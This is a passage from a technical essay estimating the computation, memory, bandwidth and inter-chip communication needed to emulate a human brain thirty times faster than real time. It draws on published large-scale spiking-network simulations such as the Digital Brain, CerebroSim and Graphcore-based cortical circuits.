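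Much of the difference between 10^15 and 10^18 comes from how often the program updates each synapse. A conventional simulation may update everything every 0.1 milliseconds. With 10^14 synapses, that makes 10^18 updates for each second of brain activity, even though only about 10^14 spikes arrive in that time. An event-driven program updates a synapse only when a spike reaches it, which could cut the arithmetic by a few orders of magnitude. The saving shrinks when neurons are densely connected and very active, because tracking the events also takes computation. Hodgkin-Huxley neurons also change continuously, so a program has to keep updating them between spikes.

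A moderately detailed emulation might divide each neuron into five Hodgkin-Huxley compartments and let synapses strengthen or weaken for short periods. With conventional updates, emulating a human brain at this level would take a cluster on the scale of xAI's original Colossus, whose 100,000 H100 chips have a theoretical peak of more than 10^20 FLOP/s. Running it thirty times faster could take as many as thirty such clusters. At any speed, the emulation could not form new memories because its synapses would undergo no long-lasting changes, so a copied adult would not gain thirty years of experience.

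### Room for the synapses

A digital mind also needs memory for its synapses. The reference case stores each synapse in one byte, for a total of 100 terabytes. A byte is eight bits, which is probably enough to record a synapse's strength. Thomas Bartol and colleagues estimated in 2015 that a synapse holds at least 4.7 bits, and other estimates that Carlsmith cites range from a quarter of a bit to about five bits.

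One byte per synapse stores the connection's strength but not which neurons it connects. In most AI networks, a number's position in a grid shows which units it connects, so the connections take up no extra space. A copied brain has irregular wiring, so its connections must be stored too, and identifying one of its 86 billion neurons takes 37 bits. One scheme that Carlsmith mentions gives each synapse 48 bits for its own identity, 36 for each of the two neurons it connects and 8 for its state. That makes 16 bytes per synapse, or 1.6 petabytes (1,600 terabytes) in all. Learning could require more. Researchers who tested the model with several fading records per synapse added 30 variables to each synapse. At one byte each, those would take up another 3 petabytes.

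The roadmap's storage estimates range from 5 × 10^15 to about 10^28 bits. The low end is 625 terabytes, about six times the reference case.

The arithmetic speed of supercomputers has grown much faster than their memory. Japan's Earth Simulator had 41 × 10^12 FLOP/s and 10 terabytes of memory in 2004. El Capitan, an American machine from 2024, has 1.74 × 10^18 FLOP/s and 5.4 petabytes. Its arithmetic is about 42,000 times faster, but its memory is only 540 times larger.

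Data transfer has also sped up less than arithmetic. Every two years, peak arithmetic speed has roughly tripled, while memory bandwidth has grown 1.6-fold and the bandwidth of links between chips 1.4-fold. Over twenty years, those rates compound to about 59,000-fold, 110-fold and 29-fold. Moving data now generally limits large brain simulations more than arithmetic does. Francesco Cremonesi and colleagues analysed several kinds of neuron simulation in 2020 and found that the main bottlenecks were memory bandwidth and the latency of links between chips.

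Memory is the first limit in the reference case too. An H100 performs about 10^15 FLOP/s at its peak and holds 80 gigabytes. In theory, 30 of them could do the arithmetic for a mind running thirty times faster than a person, but storing 100 terabytes of synapse data would take 1,250. The earlier estimate of 3,000 chips was higher because it assumed every synapse was processed a thousand times per simulated second, whether or not a spike had arrived.

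### Do neurons do far more than this?

The machine-learning researcher Tim Dettmers argued in a 2015 blog post that estimates like these miss most of what neurons do. Dendrites can produce their own spikes, which can affect whether the cell fires, so he models each neuron as a small image-recognition network that filters its inputs across its branches and over several time steps. He suspects that a single neuron is more complex than an entire image-recognition network. His estimate for the brain is about 10^21 FLOP/s. He considers this a lower bound, and it leaves out glial cells, electrical synapses, and the proteins and genes that neurons switch on and off as they work.

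Dettmers's total is high because he allows about 10^8 FLOP/s per synapse, while the reference case allows ten. He counts only about 10^13 synapses, a tenth as many as the reference case. Some of the gap in FLOP/s per synapse probably comes from his assumption that most neurons take in inputs and fire 50 to 1,000 times a second. If neurons across the whole brain fired even 50 times a second on average, they would use far more energy than the brain has.

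His point about proteins and genes is harder to dismiss, since these processes certainly matter to learning, but many of them are slow. Biologists call it rapid when a gene switches on within minutes, so a program could do a great deal of arithmetic for each such event and still average few operations per second. The neuroscientist Upinder Bhalla has suggested that chemical reactions carry out about a million computations a second in each neuron. If each computation takes about one FLOP, 10^11 neurons would need 10^17 FLOP a second. This would put the brain's chemistry at the top of Carlsmith's range rather than far beyond it.

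Another reply is that neurons are complicated, but a computer could perform their calculations directly without imitating them. Carlsmith describes a neuron that helps locusts avoid collisions. Its dendrites and cell body appear to use intricate electrical processes to carry out logarithms, multiplication and addition, which a computer can do in a few steps. He also describes a circuit of about thirty neurons in the stomachs of crabs and their relatives, which produces rhythms that control muscles. Simulating thirty Hodgkin-Huxley neurons would take about 36 million FLOP/s, but a program that only had to produce a regular rhythm would need almost no computation. Eve Marder, who studies this circuit, cautions that its biological details help it move smoothly from one rhythm to another, which most models fail to reproduce. A simpler program may therefore leave out functions of the circuit that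 its designers did not notice.

The retina gives some idea of how much computation could be saved. Hans Moravec estimated that 10^9 calculations a second would be enough to detect edges and motion as the retina does. Networks that predict the spikes of the retina's output cells need about 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s, at least ten thousand times more. Part of the difference arises because the retina also anticipates motion and adapts to changes in light, which Moravec left out. The rest may be computation used to imitate the cells rather than perform their function.

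The same overcounting can happen with computer chips. An H100 has about 80 billion transistors and a clock that ticks about 1.7 billion times a second. Counting one operation per transistor per tick would give more than 10^20 operations a second, about a hundred thousand times the chip's actual FLOP/s.

Dettmers calls it arrogant to expect better algorithms than the brain's when nobody understands how the brain learns. He adds that evolution strongly favoured efficient brains, because food limits how many neurons an animal can support. This is a good argument that brains waste little energy, but a much weaker argument that a computer couldn't do the same work with fewer FLOP/s. Evolution had to build brains from slow living cells and could not start over with a new design. Operations that are easy for a cell may also be hard for a chip, and vice versa. Dettmers sees some truth in the comparison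 with aeroplanes, which fly without copying the details of a bird. He asks which details can be left out, and nobody has a general answer.

The savings have limits. Christiano expected that for at least some tasks, the brain's methods are close to the most efficient possible and use most of its resources. A program that had to match the brain at everything would have to do those tasks too. Direct implementation also requires someone, or some training process, to find the right calculation. This is plausible for a learner that starts from nothing, because it can settle on whatever methods suit its hardware. Direct implementation helps much less with a copied adult, whose memories lie in the details of one particular brain.

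### Thirty years of operations

In the reference case, thirty years of thought take about 10^24 FLOP, so finishing within a year requires 3 × 10^16 FLOP/s. The table shows the same calculation for the other estimates, with El Capitan's peak speed for comparison.

| FLOP/s at human speed | Source of the estimate | FLOP for thirty years | FLOP/s to finish in one year | Equivalent in El Capitans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
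| 10^13 | Low mechanistic estimate | 10^22 | 3 × 10^14 | 0.0002 |
| 10^15 | Reference case | 10^24 | 3 × 10^16 | 0.02 |
| 10^17 | High mechanistic estimate | 10^26 | 3 × 10^18 | 2 |
| 10^18 | Roadmap's spiking network | 10^27 | 3 × 10^19 | 17 |
| 10^21 | Dettmers | 10^30 | 3 × 10^22 | 17,000 |

The FLOP/s figures in this table depend more on the estimate of how much computation a brain does than on the speed-up. Running thirty times faster multiplies the required FLOP/s by 30, but the estimates differ by a factor of 100 million. In the reference case, about 2 percent of El Capitan's peak arithmetic speed would be enough for a lifetime in a year, provided the rest of the machine could supply data to the arithmetic circuits fast enough.

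## How fast have brain-sized simulations run?

Researchers have run networks with as many neurons as a human brain, but slowly. The fastest run of that size with a published speed took 65 seconds of computing for each second of brain activity, so thirty years of activity would take 1,950 years at that speed. A much smaller network, simulating one square millimetre of cortex, has run more than twenty times faster than real cortex, but it has only about a 330,000th of the synapses in the reference case.

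Most of these simulations use a very simple neuron, the "leaky integrate-and-fire" model, which follows a single equation:

*C × dV/dt = −g × (V − E) + I*

V is the voltage across the cell's membrane and E is its resting value. I is the current arriving from synapses, g sets how quickly charge leaks away, and C is how much charge the membrane holds per volt. When V reaches a threshold, the neuron spikes, V drops to a reset value, and the cell cannot spike again for a moment.

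The computer moves the whole network forward in small steps, usually of 1 millisecond or 0.1 milliseconds. *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators* (Schöfmann, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2026) divides each step into four jobs. Each processor first updates the voltages of its own neurons and notes which ones have spiked. It then packs those spikes into messages and exchanges the messages with other processors. Finally, it looks up every synapse that each incoming spike reaches and adds that synapse's contribution to the receiving neuron. These jobs involve little arithmetic, and conventional machines spend most of the time waiting for data because the synapses a spike reaches are scattered across memory.

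### The Digital Brain

The 65-second figure comes from the Digital Brain, a project at Fudan University in Shanghai. *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (Lu, Du and colleagues, 2022) describes a network of 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses. The team ran it on 14,012 GPUs, each with 16 gigabytes of memory. GPUs are the type of chip that runs most AI models.

The network's layout comes from brain scans of Jianfeng Feng, who leads the project. The scans divide the brain into blocks about three millimetres across. The team gave each block a number of neurons in proportion to its grey matter, which put about 16 billion in the cortex and 69 billion in the cerebellum, the densely packed structure at the back of the brain. The team used a second type of scan to estimate how strongly each block connects to every other. The program then drew individual connections at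 random to match those estimates.

The simulation ran more slowly when the neurons fired more often. Simulating one second of activity took 65 seconds at an average of 7 spikes a second, 78.8 seconds at 15, and 118.8 seconds at 30. To fit thirty years into one year, the simulation would have to run 1,950 times faster at the lowest firing rate and about 3,560 times faster at the highest.

Seven spikes a second is well above what a real brain's energy supply allows, and the reference case assumes only one. But a lower rate would not have made the simulation much faster. Raising the rate more than fourfold, from 7 to 30 spikes a second, increased the computing time only 1.8-fold. If that trend continued downwards, one spike a second would still take a little over 50 seconds. Much of the work evidently does not depend on spikes, since the GPUs must update every neuron and synchronize with each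 other even when almost nothing fires.

The simulations can also be compared by counting synaptic events. With neurons firing 7 times a second, the Digital Brain handled about 5 trillion events per second of computing. The reference case, running thirty times faster than a brain, would have to handle 3,000 trillion, about 600 times as many. This gap is smaller than the 1,950-fold one because the Digital Brain's neurons fire seven times as often as the reference case's. But event counts would be the right measure only if computing time fell in proportion to the number of spikes, and in these runs it did not.

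Moving spikes between GPUs was one of the main difficulties. Some parts of the brain have far more connections than others, so a simple layout overloads a few GPUs with messages while the rest wait. Lu and colleagues wrote a program to assign each group of neurons to a GPU, and designed a two-level routing scheme that cut the number of links between GPUs. Together these roughly halved the peak traffic between GPUs.

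They also checked the program's accuracy. A small test network placed inside the large one fired at exactly the same times as a copy on an ordinary processor. The 1-millisecond step gave voltages that were off by about 5 percent over one simulated second, compared with steps a thousand times shorter, and the error tends to grow. The team considered this acceptable because they were fitting brain scans taken every 0.8 seconds.

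The reported averages of 1,000 incoming connections per neuron outside the cerebellum and 100 inside it give about 24 trillion synapses, half the stated total. Each neuron in the model has several types of receptor, so the stated total may count each connection twice. By either count, the network has well under the 100 trillion synapses of the reference case.

### Other large runs

*Digital Twin Brain* (Lu, Zeng and colleagues, 2023), from the same group, surveys earlier attempts. The table combines its figures with those for two newer simulations of animal brains. A node is one of the computers that make up a supercomputer, and a dash means that the sources used here do not give the figure.

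| Simulation | Neurons | Synapses | Model and time step | Machine | Average spikes a second | Real-time factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Brain | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | Simple neurons, 1 ms | 14,012 GPUs | 7 | 65 |
| Human-scale cerebellum | 68 billion | – | Layered sheets of neurons, 0.1 ms | K computer, 82,944 nodes | – | 416 |
| Compass | 65 billion | 16 trillion | Neurons of an IBM chip, 1 ms | IBM Blue Gene/Q | 8.1 | 388 |
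| Network wired by distance | 6 billion | 24.5 trillion | Spiking neurons, 0.1 ms | K computer, 63,504 nodes | 4 | 322 |
| NEST network | 1.9 billion | 11.1 trillion | Spiking neurons, 0.1 ms | K computer, 82,944 nodes | – | 2,481 |
| Cat-scale cortex | 1.6 billion | 8.9 trillion | Wiring based on cat anatomy, 0.1 ms | IBM, 147,456 processors | 19.1 | about 12,300 |
| Cat-scale cerebellum | 1 billion | – | Wiring based on cat anatomy, 1 ms | Shoubu, 1,280 processors | – | 0.78 |
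| Mouse cortex | 9 million | 26 billion | Branched neurons with ion flows | Fugaku, 145,728 nodes | – | – |
| Macaque visual areas | 4.1 million | 24.2 billion | Simple neurons | 32 GPUs | – | 15 |

These factors are not strictly comparable, because a run with 0.1-millisecond steps takes ten times as many steps per simulated second as one with 1-millisecond steps. The K computer, a Japanese supercomputer, took about 42 milliseconds to compute each step of the human-scale cerebellum, while the Digital Brain took 65. By that measure the older machine was faster, although it simulated a simpler network. To run thirty times faster than a brain, a computer would have to finish each 1-millisecond step in 33 microseconds, or each 0.1-millisecond step in 3.3 microseconds.

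IBM wrote the Compass simulator to test designs for TrueNorth, a neuromorphic chip, so the 65 billion neurons it simulated were the chip's simplified units rather than models of particular cells. Their wiring followed data from macaque brains, and they had 16 trillion synapses, about as many as a macaque's cortex. The simulation ran 388 times slower than real time.

The cat-scale cerebellum, with a billion neurons, is the only network in the table that ran faster than a brain. It simulated each second of activity in 0.78 seconds, so a large number of neurons does not by itself make a simulation slow. The cerebellum is easier to simulate than its size suggests because its neurons average only about 85 synapses each and its structure repeats very regularly. This probably let the programmers keep most connections on the same processor or nearby. But a human-level mind presumably needs a cortex,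 or something that does the same work, and cortical neurons have thousands of synapses each.

Hardware and software have improved a great deal, but most of that progress has gone into making networks larger, since most neuroscientists wanted size more than speed. An earlier IBM simulation of a rat-sized cortex, with 58 million neurons and 461 billion synapses, also ran 65 times slower than real time, with neurons firing about 7 times a second. The Digital Brain ran at the same speed with about 1,500 times as many neurons and 100 times as many synapses.

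A third approach is to simulate each neuron in more detail. A simulation of the mouse cortex, led by the Allen Institute and Japan's University of Electro-Communications, divides each neuron into many compartments along its branches and tracks the flow of ions and the voltage in each one (Dueweke, 2025). The network covers 86 connected brain regions and has about 1/9,500 as many neurons as a human brain. Running it took more than nine-tenths of the nodes in Fugaku, one of the world's fastest supercomputers.

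The macaque simulation is smaller, but its speed was measured carefully. *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* (Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulation of 32 areas of the monkey's cortex that are involved in vision, with a patch of one square millimetre representing each area. Each patch ran on its own Nvidia V100 GPU, using NEST GPU, a version of a standard program for simulating networks of neurons. Averaged over ten runs, the simulation was 15 times slower than real time.

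An older result suggests how much connecting the patches slows the simulation. In 2018, another program simulated a single patch of cortex on one V100 only 1.8 times slower than real time. Each macaque patch has about two and a half times as many synapses, which may explain part of the difference in speed. Much of the rest probably comes from sending spikes between GPUs, which Golosio and colleagues identify as the main bottleneck in large networks of simple neurons.

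### A whole cortex on JUPITER

Golosio and colleagues also expect that their method could handle 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on JUPITER, Europe's first exascale supercomputer (one that can do at least 10^18 operations a second). That would be about the size of the human cortex, with as many synapses as the reference case. They estimated what the machine could hold but had not run the simulation.

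The largest network the researchers actually ran had about 230 million neurons and 2.6 trillion synapses, wired at random, and used 1,024 GPUs on Leonardo, an Italian supercomputer. The supercomputing centre's rules did not allow larger runs. For bigger networks, the researchers had four GPUs each build its own share of the network as though thousands of others were building the rest. This shows how much memory each GPU would need and how long the network would take to build. No spikes travel through the network, so the test doesn't show how fast the simulation would run.

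Press reports have blurred the difference. Futurism's *Computer Brain* states that the team had demonstrated a network that could run on JUPITER, "effectively matching" the cortex's neurons and connections. But the same article describes what the simulation could do "once up and running", and quotes project leader Markus Diesmann of the Jülich research centre on what he hopes to learn from it.

The full run does not appear to have happened since. NVIDIA's *At ISC, JUPITER Shows What Exascale Science Looks Like*, published for a supercomputing conference in June 2026, presents four projects from the machine's first year of heavy use. The brain project is an AI model that analyses images of postmortem tissue from 21 people and does not simulate spikes. As of early October 2026, the Jülich team does not appear to have published a speed for a whole cortex.

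In *CerebroSim*, a Chinese group (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reported simulating 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on 18,432 nodes of LineShine. LineShine leads the June 2026 ranking of supercomputers at 2.198 × 10^18 operations a second, according to Scientific American's *China’s LineShine supercomputer tops global rankings*. The neurons are again leaky integrate-and-fire units, laid out from brain scans much as in the Digital Brain, but CerebroSim also models the time a spike takes to travel between neurons.

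This simulation is the closest yet to the size of the reference case, but its speed is unknown. Feng and colleagues report about 2,900 seconds of computation, but not how many seconds of brain activity that covered or how often the neurons fired. They do report that the program averaged 2.4 × 10^16 FLOP/s, not far short of the 3 × 10^16 that the reference case needs to run thirty times faster than a brain. This does not show that CerebroSim ran at nearly that speed, because the reference case allows only ten FLOP per synaptic event, while a simulation can spend most of its arithmetic updating inactive neurons.

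The same figure is about 1 percent of the peak speed of the nodes that produced it, which suggests that supercomputers are poorly suited to this work. The average message between processors carried 357 bytes, while the network links work best with messages of 4,000 to 8,000 bytes. Feng and colleagues partly overcame this mismatch by bundling small messages together and sending them while the processors were busy with other work. Compared with standard communication software, their method improved the program's overall performance by between 59 and 262 percent. The full network needed at least 4,608 nodes to fit in memory, and using four times as many made the simulation about 3.8 times faster.

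### Small circuits that outrun the brain

Simulations run faster than real time when the network is small enough for its data to stay close to the processors. Researchers usually measure their speed with a standard model of the cortex beneath one square millimetre of surface, which Tobias Potjans and Markus Diesmann built from experiments on rats and cats. It has 77,169 neurons, which average about 3 spikes a second, and about 300 million synapses. Because everyone simulates the same circuit in steps of 0.1 milliseconds, the results are easier to compare than those for whole brains.

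Schöfmann and colleagues collected the best published speeds for each type of hardware. The table leaves out neuromorphic machines, the best of which matched real time in 2019.

| Hardware | Year | Real-time factor | Times faster than real time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four ordinary processors (AMD EPYC) | 2022 | 0.53 | 1.9 |
| 345 nodes of IBM's INC-3000 (FPGAs) | 2022 | 0.25 | 4 |
| One gaming GPU (Nvidia RTX 4090) | 2023 | 0.27 | 3.7 |
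| 35 FPGA boards (neuroAIx) | 2023 | 0.05 | 20 |
| One newer FPGA (Agilex 7) | 2024 | 0.79 | 1.3 |
| Four Graphcore AI chips | 2026 | 0.044 | 22.7 |

An FPGA is a chip whose circuits engineers can rearrange after it leaves the factory. The neuroAIx group used FPGAs to build a dedicated router for spikes, which made their system about five times faster than the best GPU. But simulating a different network or type of neuron often requires redesigning the circuits.

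Schöfmann and colleagues reached the current record with Graphcore's IPU, a commercial AI chip. Each IPU has 1,472 small cores, each with its own 624 kilobytes of memory. A core can fetch data from anywhere in that memory in six clock cycles, so it spends much less time waiting for data than an ordinary processor does. Preparing the full circuit takes a little over two minutes, but recompiling for a new type of neuron adds only seconds.

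Their program arranges the cores in a grid. It splits the neurons into groups of senders along one side and groups of receivers along the other, and each core stores only the synapses from one group of senders to one group of receivers. When a neuron fires, its spike therefore goes to a known set of cores, each with the relevant synapses in its own memory. The four chips complete a full step, including the exchange of messages, in about 4.4 microseconds.

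At 22.7 times real time, the circuit runs through a day of activity in about an hour. A year of wall-clock time would cover about 23 subjective years. The researchers note that people in their field hope to reach 100 times real time, mainly to study learning over days or weeks.

Scaling this up is harder. Each synapse takes seven bytes: four for its strength, one for its delay and two to identify the neuron it reaches. Each IPU has about 0.9 gigabytes of memory, so the circuit needs at least four. The next standard models have at least ten times as many neurons and would be hard to fit into memory of this kind. Using eight IPUs for the same circuit reduced the speed from 22.7 to 15.6 times real time. The neurons need so little arithmetic that sharing it among more chips saved less time than the extra communication took. Larger or more elaborate networks might benefit more from extra chips,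 because each chip would have more work to do between messages.

### Why none of these is a mind

These simulations show how fast a machine can process spikes in a network of a given size. None of the large ones can do what a person does, and most were not designed to. Zanichelli and colleagues describe the runs near human scale as feasibility studies with simplified biology.

Learning is the most important omission for simulating a lifetime in a year. Synapses in the Digital Brain and CerebroSim do not change with experience, so either network would have exactly the same connections after thirty simulated years as it had at the start. Feng and colleagues kept CerebroSim's synapses fixed because they think too little is known to set realistic rules for learning across a whole brain.

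Fixed synapses also make large networks much easier to fit into memory. According to Golosio and colleagues, the Digital Brain does not store individual synapses. Feng and colleagues explain that if the connections are random and never change, the computer can store a short rule and use it to regenerate the same synapses each time a neuron fires. In a test on 144 nodes, this and a more compact index cut memory use to 21.8 percent of the usual amount. The method would not work for synapses that learn, because the computer would have to store what each one has learned. Simulations that have saved memory in this way may therefore have avoided one of the main demands of running a mind.

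The Digital Brain's wiring is another problem. A brain scan can show that two blocks of tissue are connected, but not which neurons connect to which or in which direction the signals go, and a block of cortex in the Digital Brain contains about 830,000 neurons. Lu and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and the small number of synapses per neuron. They also left out spike travel times and many types of receptor and ion channel. Zanichelli and colleagues report that models using a fruit fly's real wiring diagram reproduce some known activity in its circuits, but no such diagram exists for a person.

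The Digital Brain came closer to a mental task than the others. While in a scanner, Feng looked at thirty pictures and rated how pleasant he found each one on a scale from 0 to 10. The team then tried to predict his ratings from activity in the simulation. The predictions correlated with his real ratings at 0.575, which is better than chance, but the simulation was not given the pictures. The researchers used scans of Feng's visual cortex to work out what input would reproduce its activity, and fed that input to the same region of the model. They then used a statistical model, fitted to scans of his real brain, to turn the activity that spread through the simulation into ratings. The result suggests that the coarse wiring carries signals to roughly the right places, but the simulation did not form its own opinion of the pictures, as a mind would have to.

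Some researchers still expect to learn a lot from simulations of this size. Diesmann told New Scientist, as quoted by Futurism, that large networks can do "qualitatively different things than small ones". Antena 3's *Oamenii de știință se pregătesc să simuleze creierul uman* reports that Thomas Nowotny of the University of Sussex said researchers cannot simulate the brain itself, even if they can make simulations as large as one. Both views can be true, since a network can be worth studying even if it doesn't copy anyone's brain.

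The measured speeds are probably optimistic for a copied brain. Learning, realistic numbers of synapses and more detailed neurons would all add work, although better hardware and software could offset some of it. The speeds are a weaker guide to a digital mind trained from scratch. Simulated brains run slowly largely because their spikes and connections are irregular, and a trained mind could use a more orderly network that suits the chips better.

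## Why not simply add chips until it runs thirty times faster?

Adding chips speeds up a brain simulation only while each chip spends most of its time calculating. The work divides well among chips because each of the brain's hundred trillion synapses does a small job of its own, but a chip can't finish updating its neurons until spikes have arrived from neurons on other chips. The Digital Brain used 14,012 GPUs and still ran 65 times slower than real time.

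In the reference case, thirty H100s could in theory supply the arithmetic. It is harder to hold all the synapses in memory, read them fast enough, and pass spikes between chips in time.

### Room for a hundred trillion synapses

Storing the reference case's 100 terabytes takes 1,250 H100s, or 556 of Nvidia's newer B200s, which hold 180 gigabytes each. Neither number is large for the AI industry, whose biggest clusters contain a hundred thousand chips or more.

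One byte per synapse is optimistic, though. The record-setting simulation on Graphcore chips uses seven, which would raise the total to 8,750 H100s. Schöfmann and colleagues found that the circuit's activity stayed statistically correct when they stored each connection's strength in two bytes instead of four, which would lower the total to 6,250. CerebroSim, the Chinese simulation with 100 trillion synapses, needs at least 4,608 of LineShine's nodes. Each node has 64 gigabytes of fast memory and 512 gigabytes of ordinary memory, according to Feng and colleagues, so the smallest machine that can hold the network has about 2.7 petabytes, or 26 bytes per synapse, even though the program is designed to save memory. Some of the space presumably goes to neurons, message buffers and the index each processor uses to find which synapses a spike reaches.

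On-chip memory is much faster but much scarcer. A Graphcore chip has about 0.9 gigabytes, so storing the reference case entirely in on-chip memory would take 111,000 chips at one byte per synapse and nearly 800,000 at seven.

Memory therefore sets a minimum number of chips, whatever the speed-up, and anyone who can afford that many can meet it.

### Reading the synapses fast enough

The amount of data the chips must read depends on whether the program reads every synapse at every step or only those that a spike has reached.

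Suppose the program reads all 100 terabytes in every step, and each step simulates one millisecond. At thirty times human speed, it takes 30,000 steps per second of real time, so it must read 3 × 10^18 bytes a second. Nvidia rates the H100's memory bandwidth at about 3.35 terabytes a second, so 1,250 H100s can read 4.2 × 10^15 bytes a second. They would run the program 24 times slower than a brain. Reaching thirty times human speed would take about 900,000 chips.

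If the program reads a synapse only when a spike arrives, it reads each one once per subjective second on average in the reference case. The chips then have to read 3 × 10^15 bytes a second, which is just within the capacity of 1,250 H100s, at 72 percent of the maximum.

A simpler calculation gives the same result. An H100 takes 24 milliseconds to read its entire memory, so it can do this 42 times a second. If each synapse must be read once per subjective second, chips full of synapse data can run the mind at most 42 times faster than real time. Using more bytes per synapse doesn't change this limit, because storing seven bytes instead of one takes seven times as many chips, which together have seven times the bandwidth.

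The table gives the limit for several chips. The LX2 is LineShine's processor, and its row includes only the fast memory. The Graphcore bandwidth is based on the assumption that each of the chip's 1,472 cores reads eight bytes per clock tick.

| Chip | Memory | Bandwidth | Chips needed for 100 terabytes | Time to read the whole memory | Highest speed-up factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s | 1,250 | 24 ms | 42 |
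| Nvidia B200 | 180 GB | 8 TB/s | 556 | 23 ms | 44 |
| LX2 | 32 GB | 4 TB/s | 3,125 | 8 ms | 125 |
| Graphcore Bow IPU | 0.9 GB | 22 TB/s | 111,000 | 0.04 ms | 24,000 |

The B200 is hardly better than the H100 here, because its memory capacity grew almost as much as its bandwidth. Using more chips and leaving some of their memory empty raises the limit. Twice as many H100s would each hold half as many synapses and could read them twice as often.

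If learning means that every spike changes the strength of the synapse it reaches, the chip has to write each new strength back to memory, which doubles the traffic. The job would then need about 1,800 H100s instead of 1,250.

### Why scattered data is slow to read

These figures assume that a chip can use every byte it reads. GPUs fetch data from memory in blocks of at least 32 bytes, which is efficient when all 32 are needed. With 86 billion neurons and 10^14 synapses, each neuron has about 1,160 outgoing connections. If a program stores them side by side on one chip, a spike triggers one long, efficient read. If the receiving neurons are scattered at random over 1,250 chips, each chip holds on average slightly less than one of the synapses that a given spike reaches. The chip then fetches 32 bytes to use one byte, and the maximum speed-up factor falls from 42 to 1.3. Running thirty times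 faster would then take about 29,000 H100s.

The chip must also add each synapse's contribution to the receiving neuron's total, and those totals are scattered in memory too. With 1,250 chips, each would handle about 69 million neurons. At four bytes each, the totals would take up 275 megabytes, several times the H100's 50-megabyte cache, so many of these additions would require another slow access to main memory. Adding chips helps with this, because with about 7,000 of them, each chip's totals would fit in its cache.

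*Routing brain traffic through the von Neumann bottleneck* (2021) identifies spike delivery, the job of looking up synapses and adding their contributions, as the main obstacle to faster simulations of simple neurons, and attributes the delay to the time each memory access takes. *Routing brain traffic through the von Neumann bottleneck: Efficient cache usage* (2021), a companion paper, tested a network that grew along with the machine, so that each process (a running copy of the program, with its own share of the neurons) always had the same number of neurons. Delivery still took 3.9 times as long with 512 processes as with two, probably because each spike had fewer of its synapses on any one process, which made the lookups more scattered.

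Programmers can hide some of the delay. In CerebroSim, the processor fetches the next synapse while it is still working on the current one. Feng and colleagues found that this helped, but fetching further ahead helped less because the processor then loaded data that it didn't need for any spike.

A reasonable estimate for the reference case is therefore a few thousand to 30,000 H100s. The low end requires a program that keeps connected neurons together, which is easier for a mind trained from scratch than for a copied one.

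### One millisecond in 33 microseconds

More chips provide more memory and bandwidth, but they don't make messages travel faster. To run 30 times faster than real time, a simulation has to finish each one-millisecond step in 33 microseconds, including the time it takes to exchange spikes between chips. To run 1,000 times faster, it has to finish each step in one microsecond.

On LineShine, a message takes 1.07 microseconds per network hop, so 33 microseconds leave room for about thirty hops in sequence. At a factor of 1,000, the step would end before the first message arrived. Simulations with steps of 0.1 milliseconds would meet the same problem at a tenth of the speed.

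A single hop is also the best case, because each chip may have to exchange messages with many others. In *Real-time cortical simulations*, Simula, Pastorelli and colleagues (2018) simulated ten seconds of activity in a small network of 20,480 neurons. They used Intel processors joined by a fast commercial network, and the processors exchanged spikes after every simulated millisecond. The last column of the table is the total communication time divided by the 10,000 exchanges.

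| Processes | Time to simulate 10 seconds | Share of time spent on communication | Communication time per exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 31.5 s | 0.6% | 19 microseconds |
| 32 | 9.15 s | 22.7% | 210 microseconds |
| 256 | 237 s | 91.7% | 22,000 microseconds |

Going from four processes to 32 made the simulation more than three times faster, but going from 32 to 256 made it 26 times slower. The neurons produced only about 66 spikes per simulated millisecond, but every process had to exchange messages with every other, so 256 processes needed up to 65,280 messages to report them. The number of tiny messages slowed the network, which could have carried far more data.

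Larger networks can use more processes because each process has more calculating to do between exchanges. With 1.28 million neurons, the simulation ran almost eight times faster on 256 processes than on four. But at 256 processes, communication already took 48 percent of the time, and the simulation was still 56 times slower than real time.

Graphcore's chips exchange data much faster, but adding chips still lengthens each step, from about 4.4 microseconds with four chips to 6.4 with eight. The longer step would still fit easily into 33 microseconds, but a brain-sized machine would have to connect thousands of chips.

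At each step, all the chips also have to wait for the slowest thread, or separate stream of instructions. The four Graphcore chips run 35,328 threads. Schöfmann and colleagues estimate that the average thread handles 2.7 synapses per step, while the busiest handles about 18. A machine with more threads is more likely to contain an unusually busy one, so the time lost to waiting tends to grow as engineers add chips.

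### Time to spare in the brain's own wiring

Spikes take time to travel through a brain, and a simulation can use that delay to send messages between chips. If the fastest connection between neurons on two different chips would take 1.5 milliseconds in a real brain, each chip can simulate 1.5 milliseconds of activity before it needs spikes from the other. The simulation in *Efficient cache usage* exchanges spikes at this interval. At thirty times human speed, its chips would need to exchange spikes only once every 50 microseconds, even if they updated the neurons much more often.

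In such a scheme, the shortest delay sets how often all the chips must exchange spikes. The standard square millimetre of cortex includes delays as short as 0.1 milliseconds, so its chips have to exchange spikes at every step. CerebroSim avoids this by scheduling each spike by its own deadline. It first sends the spikes that must arrive by the next step, then uses spare capacity to send others early. The receiving processor holds an early spike until it is due. Spikes in Feng and colleagues' network take 76 steps to arrive on average, with a range from 1 to 354. If a step represents 0.1 milliseconds, the average spike has about 250 microseconds of wall-clock time to arrive when the simulation runs thirty times faster than real time.

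This means that adding hardware keeps increasing the speed for longer. For a quarter-sized brain, CerebroSim ran about 14 times faster on 9,216 nodes than on 576, close to the ideal of 16. For half a brain, going from 2,304 nodes to 9,216 made it about 3.7 times faster, but doubling the nodes again made it only 1.5 times faster. By then the processors were finishing their calculations before the messages were done, so they had to wait. A mind running thirty times faster than a brain would face this problem at every step, because it would have so little calculating time during which to send messages.

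The brain's layout helps too. Connections with short delays are usually short, so if neighbouring pieces of brain are assigned to neighbouring chips, the most urgent messages travel the shortest distances. A spike travelling at 10 metres a second takes 10 milliseconds to cross 10 centimetres of brain, so the machine has 330 microseconds to deliver it at a speedup of 30 and 10 microseconds at a speedup of 1,000.

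Communication between chips still limits the speed. Suppose the quickest neural connections that cross between chips would take one millisecond in a biological brain, and a complete exchange of data between neighbouring chips takes five microseconds. The mind could then run at most 200 times faster than a person, no matter how many chips it had. It could reach 30 times, but would need much faster links to reach 1,000.

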